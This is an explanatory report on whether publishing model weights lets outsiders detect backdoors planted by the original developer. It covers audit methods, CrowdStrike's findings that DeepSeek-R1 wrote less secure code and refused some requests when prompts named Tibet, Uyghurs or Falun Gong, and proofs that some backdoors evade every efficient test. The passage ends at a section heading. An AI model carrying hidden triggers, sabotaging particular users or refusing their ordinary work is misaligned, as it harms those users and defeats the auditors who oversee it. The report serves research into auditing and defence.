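# Whether open-weight release lets outsiders detect behavior planted by the original developer

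## What an open-weight release contains and what planted behavior is

An open-weight model is an AI model that anyone can download and run. Its developer publishes the weights, which are the numbers that training produced, but usually withholds the training data and much of the code. Supporters of open-weight release often argue that it makes a model checkable, since outsiders who have the complete model can search it for anything the developer hid. However, cryptographers have proved that no efficient test can detect certain kinds of hidden behavior, even a test that reads all the weights. Others accept that limit and conclude that developers should also publish the record of the training. This report concerns behavior planted by the original developer, meaning the party that trained the model from its initial random weights and then published it.

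### How training produces weights

A language model takes in text as numbers, multiplies and adds those numbers with its weights, and produces a probability for each possible next piece of text. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), which maintains the Open Source Definition for software, defines weights as the learned parameters that overlay a model's architecture, the fixed plan of its operations. Large models have billions of weights.

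Nobody writes weights by hand. Training starts from random values. The training program feeds the model a batch of text, has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word), and measures the error $L$ between the predictions and the real text. It then moves every weight $w$ a small step in the direction that lowers the error:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over trillions of tokens. That first long stage is pretraining, and shorter stages on more selective material follow it. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, give the calendar for one such run, a model with 32 billion weights. Pretraining and two follow-up stages took about 47 days on a cluster of up to 1,024 processors. Another nine days or so went to post-training, in which the model learned from example answers, then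 from pairs of better and worse answers, and finally from reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that pass a check.

A reviewer of an ordinary program can search its source code for a line that treats one user differently from the rest. A weight file has no such line, because whatever the model picked up from thousands of documents is stored only as slight shifts in a very large number of weights. The Open Source Initiative's page of answers to common questions, *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, contrasts large language models with the Linux kernel, which people wrote, developers can read, and anyone can rebuild from source. The models develop their behavior in training, often in ways that nobody can explain, and even their makers struggle to repeat a training run reliably. Researchers can still measure what happens inside a model as it runs, and a large part of the dispute is about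 how much such measurements can reveal.

### What a developer publishes and what it keeps

A typical open-weight release contains:

- the weight files, which for a large model run to many gigabytes;
- a configuration file, which gives the number and size of the model's layers;
- a tokenizer, the table and rules that cut text into tokens and number them;
- a chat template, which arranges a conversation into the single stream of text that the model expects, with markers for each speaker and sometimes default instructions;
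- inference code, the program that runs the model (or a pointer to a public library that does the same).

A competent person can read nearly everything in an open-weight release except the weights. An auditor should check the chat template, for example, because a special rule for one customer would be immediately suspicious. Existing methods are enough to find such a rule.

Developers usually keep the training record private. According to the Open Source Initiative, a release of weights alone leaves out the training code, the dataset and the intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training), and gives at best a partial account of what the data contained. The training record also includes the logs, the random seeds and the order of the training data.

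*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) uses "open-weight" for any model whose weights the public can download. Examples include DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen models, Moonshot AI's Kimi models and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which according to the paper is downloaded more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Open-weight release is now common. Clubic's *Open source ou open weights*, a French explainer, cites a catalogue dated November 2, 2026 in which 131 of the 255 language models with a classification had open weights.

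A much smaller group of developers also publishes the training record. With Olmo 3, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released the weights, the exact mixture of training tokens, the larger pools it drew them from (9 trillion tokens for pretraining alone), the training code, the logs and the intermediate checkpoints. Ettinger and colleagues class three other model families as fully open: Stanford's Marin, LLM360's K2-V2 and Apertus, from a publicly funded Swiss project. Ai2's first paper in the series, *OLMo* (2024), notes that the earlier models Pythia and BLOOM came with their data, code and checkpoints at a time when most developers released only weights and inference code. Fully open models can also perform well. On the reasoning tests in the Olmo 3 paper, the 32-billion-weight version came close to a Qwen 3 model of the same size.

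OSI's definition of open-source AI falls between these two levels. Version 1.0, from October 2024, requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and "data information", meaning enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must describe all the data, including any it cannot share, and must list the data that is public or that others can obtain or buy, and where to get it. As Clubic points out, the definition does not require the developer to publish the dataset itself. OSI's FAQ is stricter, requiring the developer to share any data that the law allows others to copy and pass on.

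The security technologist Bruce Schneier criticized this compromise in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”*. He called the definition terrible because it permits secret training data, which he regards as the true source code of a neural network. Open Source Initiative staff reply that requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and exclude fields such as medicine, where privacy law forbids sharing it. Under the definition, a model can qualify as open source even when auditors can't see some of its training data.

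The definition is still in force, and the Open Source Initiative (OSI) still listed version 1.0 on its website on December 1, when it posted *ATO 2026* (2026). OSI's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) announces a series of gatherings on the definition's future, starting in October 2026. OSI treats a system as either open or not. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* favors a gradient, with separate judgments for data, code, weights and documentation. Separate judgments are more useful to an auditor because each component supports different checks.

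| Component | Typical open-weight release | OSI definition 1.0 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final weights | Yes | Required | Yes |
| Training code | No | Required | Yes |
| Training data | No | Full description required; no clause requires the dataset itself | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | Optional | Yes |
| Training logs | No | No mention | Yes |

### Planted behavior, backdoors and triggers

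Suppose a developer publishes a model that writes sound code for nearly everyone. When it works on files that belong to one particular bank, though, it leaves a security hole that looks like an ordinary mistake. If the developer deliberately trained the model to do this and told nobody, this is planted behavior. It is also a backdoor, which is planted behavior that appears only under a particular condition, called the trigger. Here the trigger is the sign that the code belongs to the bank, but a trigger can also be a phrase, a date, a topic or a combination of these.

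Planted behavior doesn't need a trigger. A model that always steers customers toward its developer's cloud service without disclosing it has planted behavior but no backdoor, and ordinary users have a fair chance of noticing it. Some behavior that looks similar falls outside the term. A model that writes insecure code for everyone because it learned from sloppy examples has a defect, and a model that refuses certain political questions under its developer's published policy is following a disclosed rule. The term also excludes data poisoning, in which an outsider slips doctored text into public web pages that a developer later collects for training, though this can put a working backdoor in an honest developer's model. These cases can look identical to a bank using the model, because planted behavior, a defect and poisoned data can all produce the same insecure code.

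### What an auditor can reach, and what an audit can conclude

The weakest form of access is black-box access, in which the auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that every audit of an AI system should have at least black-box access, partly because the evidence then certainly comes from the system under test. They use "gray-box" for access with some extra information, such as the probabilities the model assigned to its possible outputs. Weight access, which the technical literature calls white-box access, means possession of the complete model. The auditor can run it without limit or supervision, watch its internal values, and change it to see what happens. Access to the training record is a further level that weight access does not include.

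Random prompting is a poor way to find a backdoor. If one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, an auditor who tries a million random prompts has a chance of $1-(1-10^{-9})^{10^6}$, or about 0.1%, of finding it. Cen and Alur consider access to the whole training pipeline often unnecessary for audits at scale. In their case study, New York City's law on hiring software, the auditor knows in advance what to measure, whereas someone searching for a backdoor does not know which prompts to try.

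An audit for planted behavior can end in four different findings, and reports of "detection" often blur them.

The auditor may flag the model as suspect. Some measurement looks abnormal, though nobody can yet say what the model does or when. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a statistical hypothesis test, in which the auditor presumes the system sound until the evidence crosses a threshold, and the choice of threshold fixes how often the audit accuses an innocent system. That rate matters a great deal when backdoors are rare. Take a detector that catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones, and suppose that one published model in a hundred has a backdoor. Out of 1,000 models it will flag nine of the ten guilty ones and about 50 of the 990 innocent ones. A flagged model is then guilty about 15% of the time. (These figures are invented; the arithmetic holds for any detector.)

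Trigger recovery is a much stronger finding because the auditor can name the condition that activates the backdoor, and anyone with the same weights can repeat the demonstration. In the bank example, a skeptic could give the model the bank's files, then another firm's, and compare the code it writes in each case.

Recovering a trigger proves what the model does, but not whether the developer, a rogue employee or a stranger with poisoned web pages planted it. Cen and Alur list developers' intentions among the things that black-box audits cannot address. Access to the weights gives only limited help, because they result from training and don't record who intended what. Evidence of intent has to come mostly from the training record, internal documents or witnesses. Such evidence can surface before anyone has found the trigger, for example if an employee hands over the instructions to plant it.

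The last possible finding is that the model contains no planted behavior. A government or a bank would most like to hear this, but it is a claim about every input the model could receive. An auditor whose test finds nothing has only failed to reject the presumption that the model is sound, which is weaker than proving that it is.

### Why the original developer is the harder suspect

Open-weight models often pass through many hands, and Casper and colleagues note that this makes it easier for a single actor to introduce a backdoor. But when someone downloads a published model, alters it and uploads the result, an auditor can compare the two versions and concentrate on what changed.

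The original developer need not leave anything like that. It chose the data, wrote the training code, set the random starting values and decided which checkpoints to keep. It could have planted the behavior in any of the stages that Ettinger and colleagues describe, or from the first day of pretraining, in which case no clean version ever existed. The developer may also withhold intermediate versions, even those that appear clean. Qwen 3 32B, for instance, was released without its base model, the version that exists after pretraining and before post-training. Where a developer does publish a base model, an auditor has no special reason to trust it, because it comes from the developer under suspicion. The same is true of the training record, which the developer also writes.

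An audit of published weights covers only those weights. The developer's own website may run a different model, or the same model with different instructions and filters, and the developer can replace it at any time. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI returned GPT-4o to an earlier version after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and tended to encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, whose copies nobody can withdraw. A bank that downloads the audited files and runs them itself can rely on the audit as long as it doesn't change them. If it sends its code to the developer's website instead, it has black-box access to a system that the auditor may never have examined.

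## The case that published weights let outsiders find planted behavior

When Meta released its Llama 2 models in July 2023, it believed that opening them to the public would make them safer because many outside developers would adapt and tinker with them, Fortune (2023) reported. Later that year, more than 1,800 people, including Yann LeCun of Meta and Bruce Schneier, signed Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, which says that "increasing public access and scrutiny makes technology safer, not more dangerous". In a submission to the US Senate, Mozilla added that openness lets governments and public interest groups examine the technology and flag bias and security flaws.

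Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the argument its best-known form in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He separated unintentional harm from intentional harm. He expected open models to do better on unintentional harm because they "can be widely scrutinized", as open-source software had been. By intentional harm he meant misuse by bad actors, and he argued, in a passage that Columbia Journalism Review quotes, that larger actors who have AI can check the power of smaller bad ones. Neither category covers a developer that plants behavior in its own model.

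A year later Zuckerberg was more guarded, citing risks from superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). The broader claim kept gaining supporters, however. On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and others published *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, a letter against restrictions on open-weight models. The signatories warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect", whereas many teams can find and repair the vulnerabilities of open ones (Nvidia's copy). The letter had 25 signatory companies at first (Fortune, 2026) and 235 by Willison's count (2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Google and OpenAI joined within days, but Anthropic did not (Axios, 2026, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*). Zuckerberg returned to the cause that August with a 6,500-word essay (Nolan, 2026,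 *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*).

These statements mostly concern flaws, misuse and market power. To cover behavior planted by the original developer, the argument needs six premises:

- Everyone who downloads the model receives the same file, and the file does not change.
- Nobody needs the developer's permission to inspect it.
- The model's internals allow stronger tests than questions and answers do.
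- Planting leaves traces that such tests can find.
- People who find something publish it.
- The file stays available to later and better tools, and this prospect deters developers from planting anything.

### A fixed file that anyone may inspect

Two people can easily confirm that they hold the same file by comparing hashes. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a string of 64 characters, and changing a single weight changes the string. If an auditor prints that string in the audit report, a bank can check that it is about to run the file the auditor examined. The developer therefore can't secretly give auditors one model and customers another, as it could on its own website. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) warns of a related problem when auditors can only query a model. A developer that knows the test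 questions can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

In practice, one model often comes in several files. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, describes an example in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The weights of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, exist in a 16-bit version and an 8-bit version, which stores each number less precisely. CAISI tested the 8-bit version because Z.ai seemed to serve that one to its users. It then reproduced two of Z.ai's published benchmark results to make sure that the rounding and its own setup had not distorted the model. An audit report therefore has to name the file it covers, but this is a clerical matter and doesn't affect the premise.

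Outsiders can inspect an open-weight model without the developer's permission. Casper and colleagues observe that, as far as the public knew, developers of the leading proprietary systems had given outside auditors only black-box access and limited documentation, and had done even this voluntarily. They propose ways to give auditors deeper access without leaking the model: remote interfaces that run an auditor's analysis on the developer's servers, secure rooms at the developer's offices, and confidentiality rules borrowed from financial auditing. An open-weight release makes these arrangements unnecessary. It also lets auditors work unannounced, so the developer has no chance to prepare.

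Hardware is the remaining barrier. DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, has 671 billion weights. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of eight 80-gigabyte processors. Most people who download models can't afford the hardware to run one this large, though universities, security companies and governments can.

### What access to the internals adds

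Casper and colleagues make the most detailed case that access to weights improves an audit. Several of the techniques they survey are relevant to planted behavior.

The most direct is a guided search for inputs that make the model misbehave. An auditor with black-box access has to guess a prompt, read the answer and guess again. An auditor with the weights can calculate how a small change in the input would raise or lower the probability of a particular output. Training adjusts the weights $w$ and leaves the text alone. This search does the opposite:

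$$x \leftarrow x + \eta \, \frac{\partial}{\partial x} \log p_w(y \mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt in numerical form and $y$ is the output that the auditor is looking for. The method works well for images, whose pixels can change by tiny amounts. Text is harder because one word can't change gradually into another, so techniques for language models use the gradient to choose promising substitutions or work with a smooth approximation. They find strings that look like gibberish to people and that nobody would have typed by chance.

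This search has two limitations as a way to find backdoors. The auditor must specify $y$ in advance, which is easy for a forbidden phrase but hard for a security hole that could take many forms. Also, a string that makes a model misbehave may exploit an ordinary weakness rather than a planted one. Researchers have found such strings for models that nobody suspects of having backdoors.

Another technique leaves the prompt alone and alters the values inside the model as it runs. If $h$ stands for the internal values at some layer, the auditor looks for a small change $\delta$ that brings out the bad output:

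$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \log p_w(y \mid h + \delta)$$

Casper and colleagues name backdoors among the failures that may be easier to find by altering a model's internal activations, because the inner layers represent concepts more abstractly than the raw text does. If even fairly large changes fail to trigger the behavior, an auditor has some evidence that it is absent. If a change does trigger it, the result is harder to interpret, since perhaps no real prompt would put the model into that state.

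Researchers can also test what information a model's internal values contain. The paper gives the example of a model that might flatter conservative and liberal users differently. If a classifier can't distinguish the two kinds of user from the internal values, the model probably can't treat them differently. This test would help less with a model that sabotages one bank's code, because the bank's name is in the prompt and would also be detectable in the internal values of a model that sabotages nothing.

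Casper and colleagues argue that queries can show that a failure exists, but no finite number of them can guarantee that none does. A thorough understanding of the model's mechanism, by contrast, could count as evidence that a failure is absent. Nobody has yet achieved such an understanding of a large model, and they acknowledge that the tools are immature and that scaling up the analysis is an open challenge. They consider black-box access insufficient but don't claim that access to weights is enough, and they recommend that auditors also see code, data and internal documents.

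### Traces, publication and deterrence

The premise about traces is partly correct, since planted behavior must leave a trace in the file. The file and the prompt together fix the probabilities of every answer, so if a model behaves differently when the trigger is present, something in the file must produce the difference. But a trace can exist without anyone being able to find it in a reasonable time. Similarly, the product of two large primes completely determines them, but no published method can recover them on an ordinary computer in a human lifetime. The undetectability theorems are an objection to the step from a trace existing to someone being able to find it.

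Outsiders who find planted behavior mostly have incentives to publish it, which supports the case for openness. A security company that exposes planted behavior in a famous model gains attention and customers, and governments like to publicize the faults of rival countries' products. But an intelligence service or criminal group that recovered a trigger would have strong reason to keep it secret and use it. Clean results also rarely make news, so outsiders can't tell whether many teams have examined a model or none have.

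Deterrence depends on time. If auditors have an independent chance $q$ each year of exposing a backdoor, the chance of exposure within $n$ years is $1-(1-q)^n$. If $q$ is 5%, an invented figure, that comes to about 40% over ten years. A developer that cares about its reputation in ten years should worry, especially because it cannot recall the copies. But if no efficient test can find the backdoor, $q$ may stay near zero however long the weights remain available. A developer that wants the backdoor for a single operation in the near future may also not be deterred by the risk of later exposure. And exposure harms the developer only if people believe it acted on purpose.

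### What outsiders have found in released models

The best real examples concern Chinese open-weight models, which outsiders have examined heavily for political reasons as well as technical ones.

Political censorship was the easiest thing to find. Users of DeepSeek's app saw at once that it would not discuss the Tiananmen massacre of June 4, 1989, but a filter in the app could have caused this. People who downloaded the model could rule that out. Human Rights in China's *China's DeepSeek AI Model Toes the Party Line* describes a user who ran DeepSeek locally and found that it repeated propaganda lines. The slant can also appear without a political question. In UnderReported China's *How Chinese AI Models Spread Propaganda and Censorship Globally*, an overview of several investigations, DeepSeek answers a question about the atrocities in the Ukrainian town of Bucha and adds, unprompted, that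 China has "consistently supported peace and dialogue".

Some of this censorship depends on the language of the prompt. CAISI found Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking highly censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. An auditor who worked only in English would have missed most of the censorship. However, simple questions in Chinese were enough to find it, and asking them didn't require access to the weights.

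CAISI published its first large evaluation of DeepSeek on September 30, 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that the evaluators compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. They tried to hijack agents, which are models that act on a user's behalf, by feeding them malicious instructions. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model followed those instructions 12 times as often, on average, as the American frontier models. With a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals, the same DeepSeek model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. DeepSeek's models also echoed four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

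These tests measure how a model answers familiar kinds of questions, and an auditor could have run them through a website. Having the weights gives the auditor control over the test. For its 2026 assessment of GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the files and ran them on its own servers, and it cautions that the developer's service might give different results, particularly on security and safeguards. The hijacking figures also don't point to planted behavior. GLM-5.2, which is also Chinese, resisted all the publicly known hijacking attacks in CAISI's tests, so ordinary differences in safety training seem a more likely cause than a plan shared by Chinese developers.

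*Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), from the American security company CrowdStrike, reports an experiment on the full DeepSeek-R1 model that closely resembles the bank example. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and added descriptions of the supposed client that were irrelevant to the programming, such as "for a financial institution based in Tibet". They used 121 variants of this wording and gave each model in the study every combination of task and variant five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model then scored the security of the code from 1 to 5. It identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy on 85 answers that a human had also scored.

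With no description attached, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, close to the 16% that Lawfare cites for a Western open model. When the client was an industrial control system in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50% in relative terms, or about eight percentage points. This result alone is not overwhelming evidence, because each variant produced only 250 answers, of which 68 were flawed with the Tibet description and about 48 without it. If the answers count as independent samples, the gap is slightly more than two standard errors, and about six of the 121 variants would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance. The overall pattern is more persuasive, because mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a spiritual movement banned in China) all made the code less secure.

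Earlier evidence pointed in the same direction. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* relays CrowdStrike results that the Washington Post had published. DeepSeek's answers were insecure or faulty about 23% of the time for ordinary requests and more than 42% of the time for projects linked to the Islamic State. According to Tom's Hardware, Helen Toner of Georgetown University told the Post that people had worried about behavior like this "largely without evidence".

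In a follow-up, CrowdStrike asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community. The site had a working sign-up form and a page for administrators, but no real login check, so anyone could open the administrators' page. Every repetition of the request produced severe vulnerabilities. A request for a football fan club's site also produced flaws, but they were much milder.

R1 refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases. It often worked out a detailed plan in its reasoning text, the notes it writes before an answer, and then declined in one sentence. CrowdStrike ran the model without any outside filter, so it could conclude that the refusals came from the weights.

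In this experiment, CrowdStrike only prompted the model and graded its answers. Having its own copy let it rule out interference from DeepSeek's servers, but the published method doesn't use gradients or inspect internal values. The case is therefore good evidence for the value of a fixed file that anyone may test, but it doesn't support the premise that the internals reveal more. CrowdStrike also knew roughly where to look, and concedes that political biases were "to some extent" easy to anticipate. Its list of descriptions would not have included something as hard to anticipate as the internal file names of one particular bank.

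### Telling planting from accident

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. However, FDD (2025), a policy brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, presents CrowdStrike's finding as part of a combined threat of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage".

It suggests an accident instead. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have added training steps to comply. Those steps could have taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with something bad, which could then have affected the code it wrote. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues had described a related effect, emergent misalignment, in which models trained only to write insecure code also gave hostile answers to questions unrelated to programming. The Decoder mentions another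 innocent explanation, that the training data may contain fewer good programming examples connected with places like Tibet.

CrowdStrike's report contains some evidence against the thin-data explanation. The company also tested a smaller model, which DeepSeek had made by training an existing 70-billion-weight Llama model on R1's answers, and found that it often showed even stronger biases. The smaller model's original training data came from Meta, so at least part of the pattern probably passed to it through R1's answers. But this could have happened whether the pattern came from a deliberate rule or was a side effect of political training. Such traits also do not always pass on. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model that the company CTGT distilled from a DeepSeek model and that spoke plainly about the detention of Uyghurs.

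The flaws themselves look more like an accident. Some of the code that R1 wrote for the Tibetan client wasn't valid PHP and would not have run, and a saboteur who wants secret access to a payment system has no use for a payment system that doesn't work. The high rate for the Islamic State also fits a general association with disfavored groups better than a plan aimed at Beijing's domestic critics. But this reasoning works only against a clumsy saboteur. In the terms of probability theory,

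$$\frac{P(\text{planted} \mid E)}{P(\text{accident} \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid \text{planted})}{P(E \mid \text{accident})} \times \frac{P(\text{planted})}{P(\text{accident})}$$

where $E$ is what the auditor observed. A developer that wants deniability will design its backdoor to look like an accident, which pushes the first fraction on the right toward 1. The observation then leaves the auditor with whatever suspicion he or she began with. More prompts would measure the behavior more precisely, but they wouldn't change that fraction much.

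Defenders of openness can fairly reply that finding the behavior is enough to protect users. Once outsiders' tests have shown that R1 writes weaker code for a bank in Lhasa, the bank can choose another model without knowing why. Deterring developers also requires evidence of intent, because a developer that can plausibly claim the behavior was an accident loses little when someone exposes it. For that evidence, Casper and colleagues look to datasets and training details, which can help trace a risk to an intentional choice, and to internal evaluation reports, which show how the developer responded to what it found. CrowdStrike notes that Chinese law obliges providers to explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities. Officials in Beijing may therefore be able to determine whether the behavior was intentional, even though the people who downloaded the weights cannot.

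### Many eyes and the xz backdoor

The argument rests on an old maxim of open-source software, that with enough eyes on the code every bug becomes easy to find. Its hardest recent test came in March 2024. Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who also works on the PostgreSQL database, was running speed tests on a development version of Debian Linux when he noticed that remote logins used too much processor time and took about half a second longer than they should. He traced the delay to a backdoor in xz Utils, a small compression package that many Linux systems include. The backdoor would have let whoever held a particular secret key run commands on affected machines.

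A contributor using the name Jia Tan had done useful work on xz for more than two years and had become one of its maintainers. The malicious code was hidden in files disguised as test data. The script that activated it was in the packaged releases but not in the public source repository, where a reviewer would normally look. The first infected version had been out for about five weeks when the backdoor was found. It had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora, and within a few more months it might have reached the stable versions that companies run on their servers.

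Both sides can cite this case. Openness let Freund investigate a hunch about someone else's software without asking permission, and other engineers analyzed the code within days of his publishing what he found. But review did not catch the backdoor. Freund found it because a bug in the attacker's work slowed down a login while he happened to be measuring, and because he was unusually persistent.

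Model weights give outsiders even fewer advantages than xz did. A typical language model does almost the same amount of arithmetic for each token whether or not a trigger is present, so a backdoor would cause no telltale delay. The xz project also had trustworthy earlier versions that Linux distributions could return to, but if a model's original developer planted the behavior, there may never have been a trustworthy version. A model's popularity doesn't ensure that anyone reviews it, either. NIST reports that downloads of DeepSeek's models rose nearly 1,000% after January 2025, but a download count doesn't distinguish people searching for backdoors from people building chatbots.

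Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, made a similar objection to the comparison with software. Columbia Journalism Review reports his view that open source works well for operating systems but that outsiders can't scrutinize AI models in the same way. The xz backdoor illustrates his point. The engineers who analyzed it never had the attacker's secret key, so they couldn't have used the backdoor, but they could prove what it was for by reading the instructions that checked for the key.

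## The case that weights cannot rule out planted behavior

The engineers who analyzed the xz backdoor could read the instructions that checked for the attacker's key. A weight file has no readable instructions, so a similar check could be encoded in its billions of numbers without anyone recognizing it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) defined an undetectable backdoor as one that escapes every practical test, and proved that such backdoors exist for some kinds of model if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

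### A bank buys a loan model

In their example, a bank hires a fictional company, Snoogle, to train a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested loan amount as input, and approves or refuses the loan.

The bank can easily check the model's accuracy by running it on labeled applications it has kept back and counting the errors. Snoogle would struggle to cheat on this test, but the test covers only the kinds of application the bank usually receives. Snoogle could build the model so that a tiny change to any application, for example in the last digits of the requested amount, always produces approval. It could then sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them which digits to change.

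Snoogle is the original developer here, and the trigger is a change that only the holder of a secret key knows how to make. Snoogle has less freedom than the developer of an open-weight model, because the bank can choose the training algorithm and data. Some of the results hold even under those restrictions.

### Honest training, backdoored training and the key

Honest training takes labeled examples and some random numbers and returns a classifier $h$. Two honest runs on the same data give different classifiers because the random numbers differ. Honest training could therefore have produced any of a vast number of models, so an auditor has no single correct model to compare a suspect one with.

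Backdoored training takes the same kind of examples and returns two things, a classifier $\tilde h$ and a secret key. With the key, its holder can turn an input $x$ into a nearby input $x'$ that gets the opposite answer:

$$\tilde h(x') = -\tilde h(x), \qquad \|x' - x\| \le \gamma$$

The two possible answers are $+1$ and $-1$, and $\gamma$ limits how far the input may move.

Now let $D$ be any test that examines a model and outputs 1 for "looks honest" or 0 for "looks backdoored". The quality of the test is the gap

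$$\left|\Pr[D(h)=1]-\Pr[D(\tilde h)=1]\right|$$

where the probabilities cover the random choices in the training and in the test. A perfect test has a gap of 1. A test that ignores the model and flips a coin has a gap of 0. Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if the gap is negligible for every efficient test.

"Efficient" and "negligible" have technical meanings that depend on a number $n$, the security parameter, which measures the size of the problem the auditor faces. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of $n$, such as $n^3$. A gap is negligible if, as $n$ grows, it eventually falls below one over every fixed power of $n$, such as $1/n^{10}$. For example, $2^{-n}$ is negligible. At $n=100$ it is already less than one in $10^{30}$, while $1/n^3$ is still one in a million.

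The standard is this strict because repeating a test can reveal even a small gap. An auditor whose test had a gap of one in a million could, in principle, run it on about a trillion models from the same trainer and see the difference in the totals. No feasible number of repetitions would reveal a negligible gap.

Under this definition, the bank also cannot detect the backdoor by checking accuracy. Measuring accuracy is an efficient test, so an undetectably backdoored classifier must be about as accurate as an honestly trained one, and inputs that trigger the backdoor must be extremely rare in ordinary data.

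It assumes that someone has specified what counts as honest training, as the bank does in its contract with Snoogle. People who download an open-weight model usually don't know the developer's training procedure, so they can't say precisely what an honestly trained version would look like.

### Any model, if the auditor can only ask questions

The first theorem applies to every training procedure, but only when auditors have black-box access. It assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

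One-way functions make digital signatures possible. The owner of a private key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody can forge one in a reasonable time without the private key. In the first theorem, the backdoored model gives the same answers as the original model except on inputs that contain a valid signature. An auditor without the private key has no efficient way to produce such an input, however cleverly they choose their prompts, and so never sees the two models disagree. A trigger that appears in one prompt in a billion would be much easier to find, because random guessing would eventually hit it and a clever choice of prompts might hit it sooner.

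Part of the guarantee holds even against an auditor who has the weights. No efficient procedure can find an input on which the backdoored model and the original differ, so the auditor cannot recover the trigger. But Goldwasser and colleagues concede that the auditor may still be able to tell that the model contains a backdoor, because the network has to include a signature check, which they did not try to hide. They also describe a version whose signature check would look more like an ordinary trained network, but they could not prove that inspection would fail to detect it.

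Like the xz engineers, an auditor who did recognize a signature check inside a loan model could show what the mechanism is for but could not use it. The first theorem therefore partly supports the case for open-weight release, because it describes a backdoor that no black-box audit can catch but that access to the weights might expose.

The signature scheme also has a property that Goldwasser and colleagues call non-replicability, which means that examples of the trigger don't help anyone make new ones. If the bank caught a hundred doctored applications, it would know something was wrong, but it still could not produce a new one.

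### Some models, even if the auditor reads every weight

The second theorem is the one that threatens weight-based audits. It applies to a training method called random Fourier features, which Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced in 2007. The method produces a small network with one hidden layer:

$$h(x)=\operatorname{sign}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{m} w_i\cos\big(2\pi(g_i\cdot x+b_i)\big)\right)$$

The numbers $g_i$ and $b_i$ in the first layer are random. Training sets only the output weights $w_i$, which determine how much each cosine counts toward the answer.

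Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can plant a white-box undetectable backdoor in such a network, provided that certain lattice problems are hard. An auditor cannot efficiently detect the backdoor even with the complete network and all the training data. The trainer can run exactly the algorithm the customer asked for on exactly the data the customer supplied. Only the random numbers in the first layer differ from those of an honest run. They contain a hidden pattern, but no efficient test can distinguish them from ordinary random numbers without the key.

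A customer could therefore receive valid proof that the trainer ran the right program on the right data and still have a backdoored model, so it matters who chooses the random numbers.

The theorem covers every efficient test, including tests nobody has invented yet. Goldwasser and colleagues give spectral methods as an example of existing detectors that must fail here. These methods look for unusual statistical patterns in a model's internal values.

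"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" makes a similar claim for a second kind of network, with one hidden layer of random ReLU units. (A ReLU unit leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.) This result is more preliminary because the proof is a sketch, the training method does little more than average the units and compare the result with a threshold, and the backdoor works in only one direction. One direction would be enough for a loan applicant, who only needs to turn a refusal into an approval. The claim also depends on a different assumption, the planted clique conjecture, which says that no efficient method can tell a random set of connections between points from one in which somebody has secretly linked all the points in a modest-sized group to each other.

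The white-box backdoor makes the same secret change to every input, so anyone who sees one input before and after the change can doctor others. The signature version doesn't have this weakness. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor in natural training procedures could be both white-box undetectable and non-replicable.

### Why an auditor who found it could break a lattice problem

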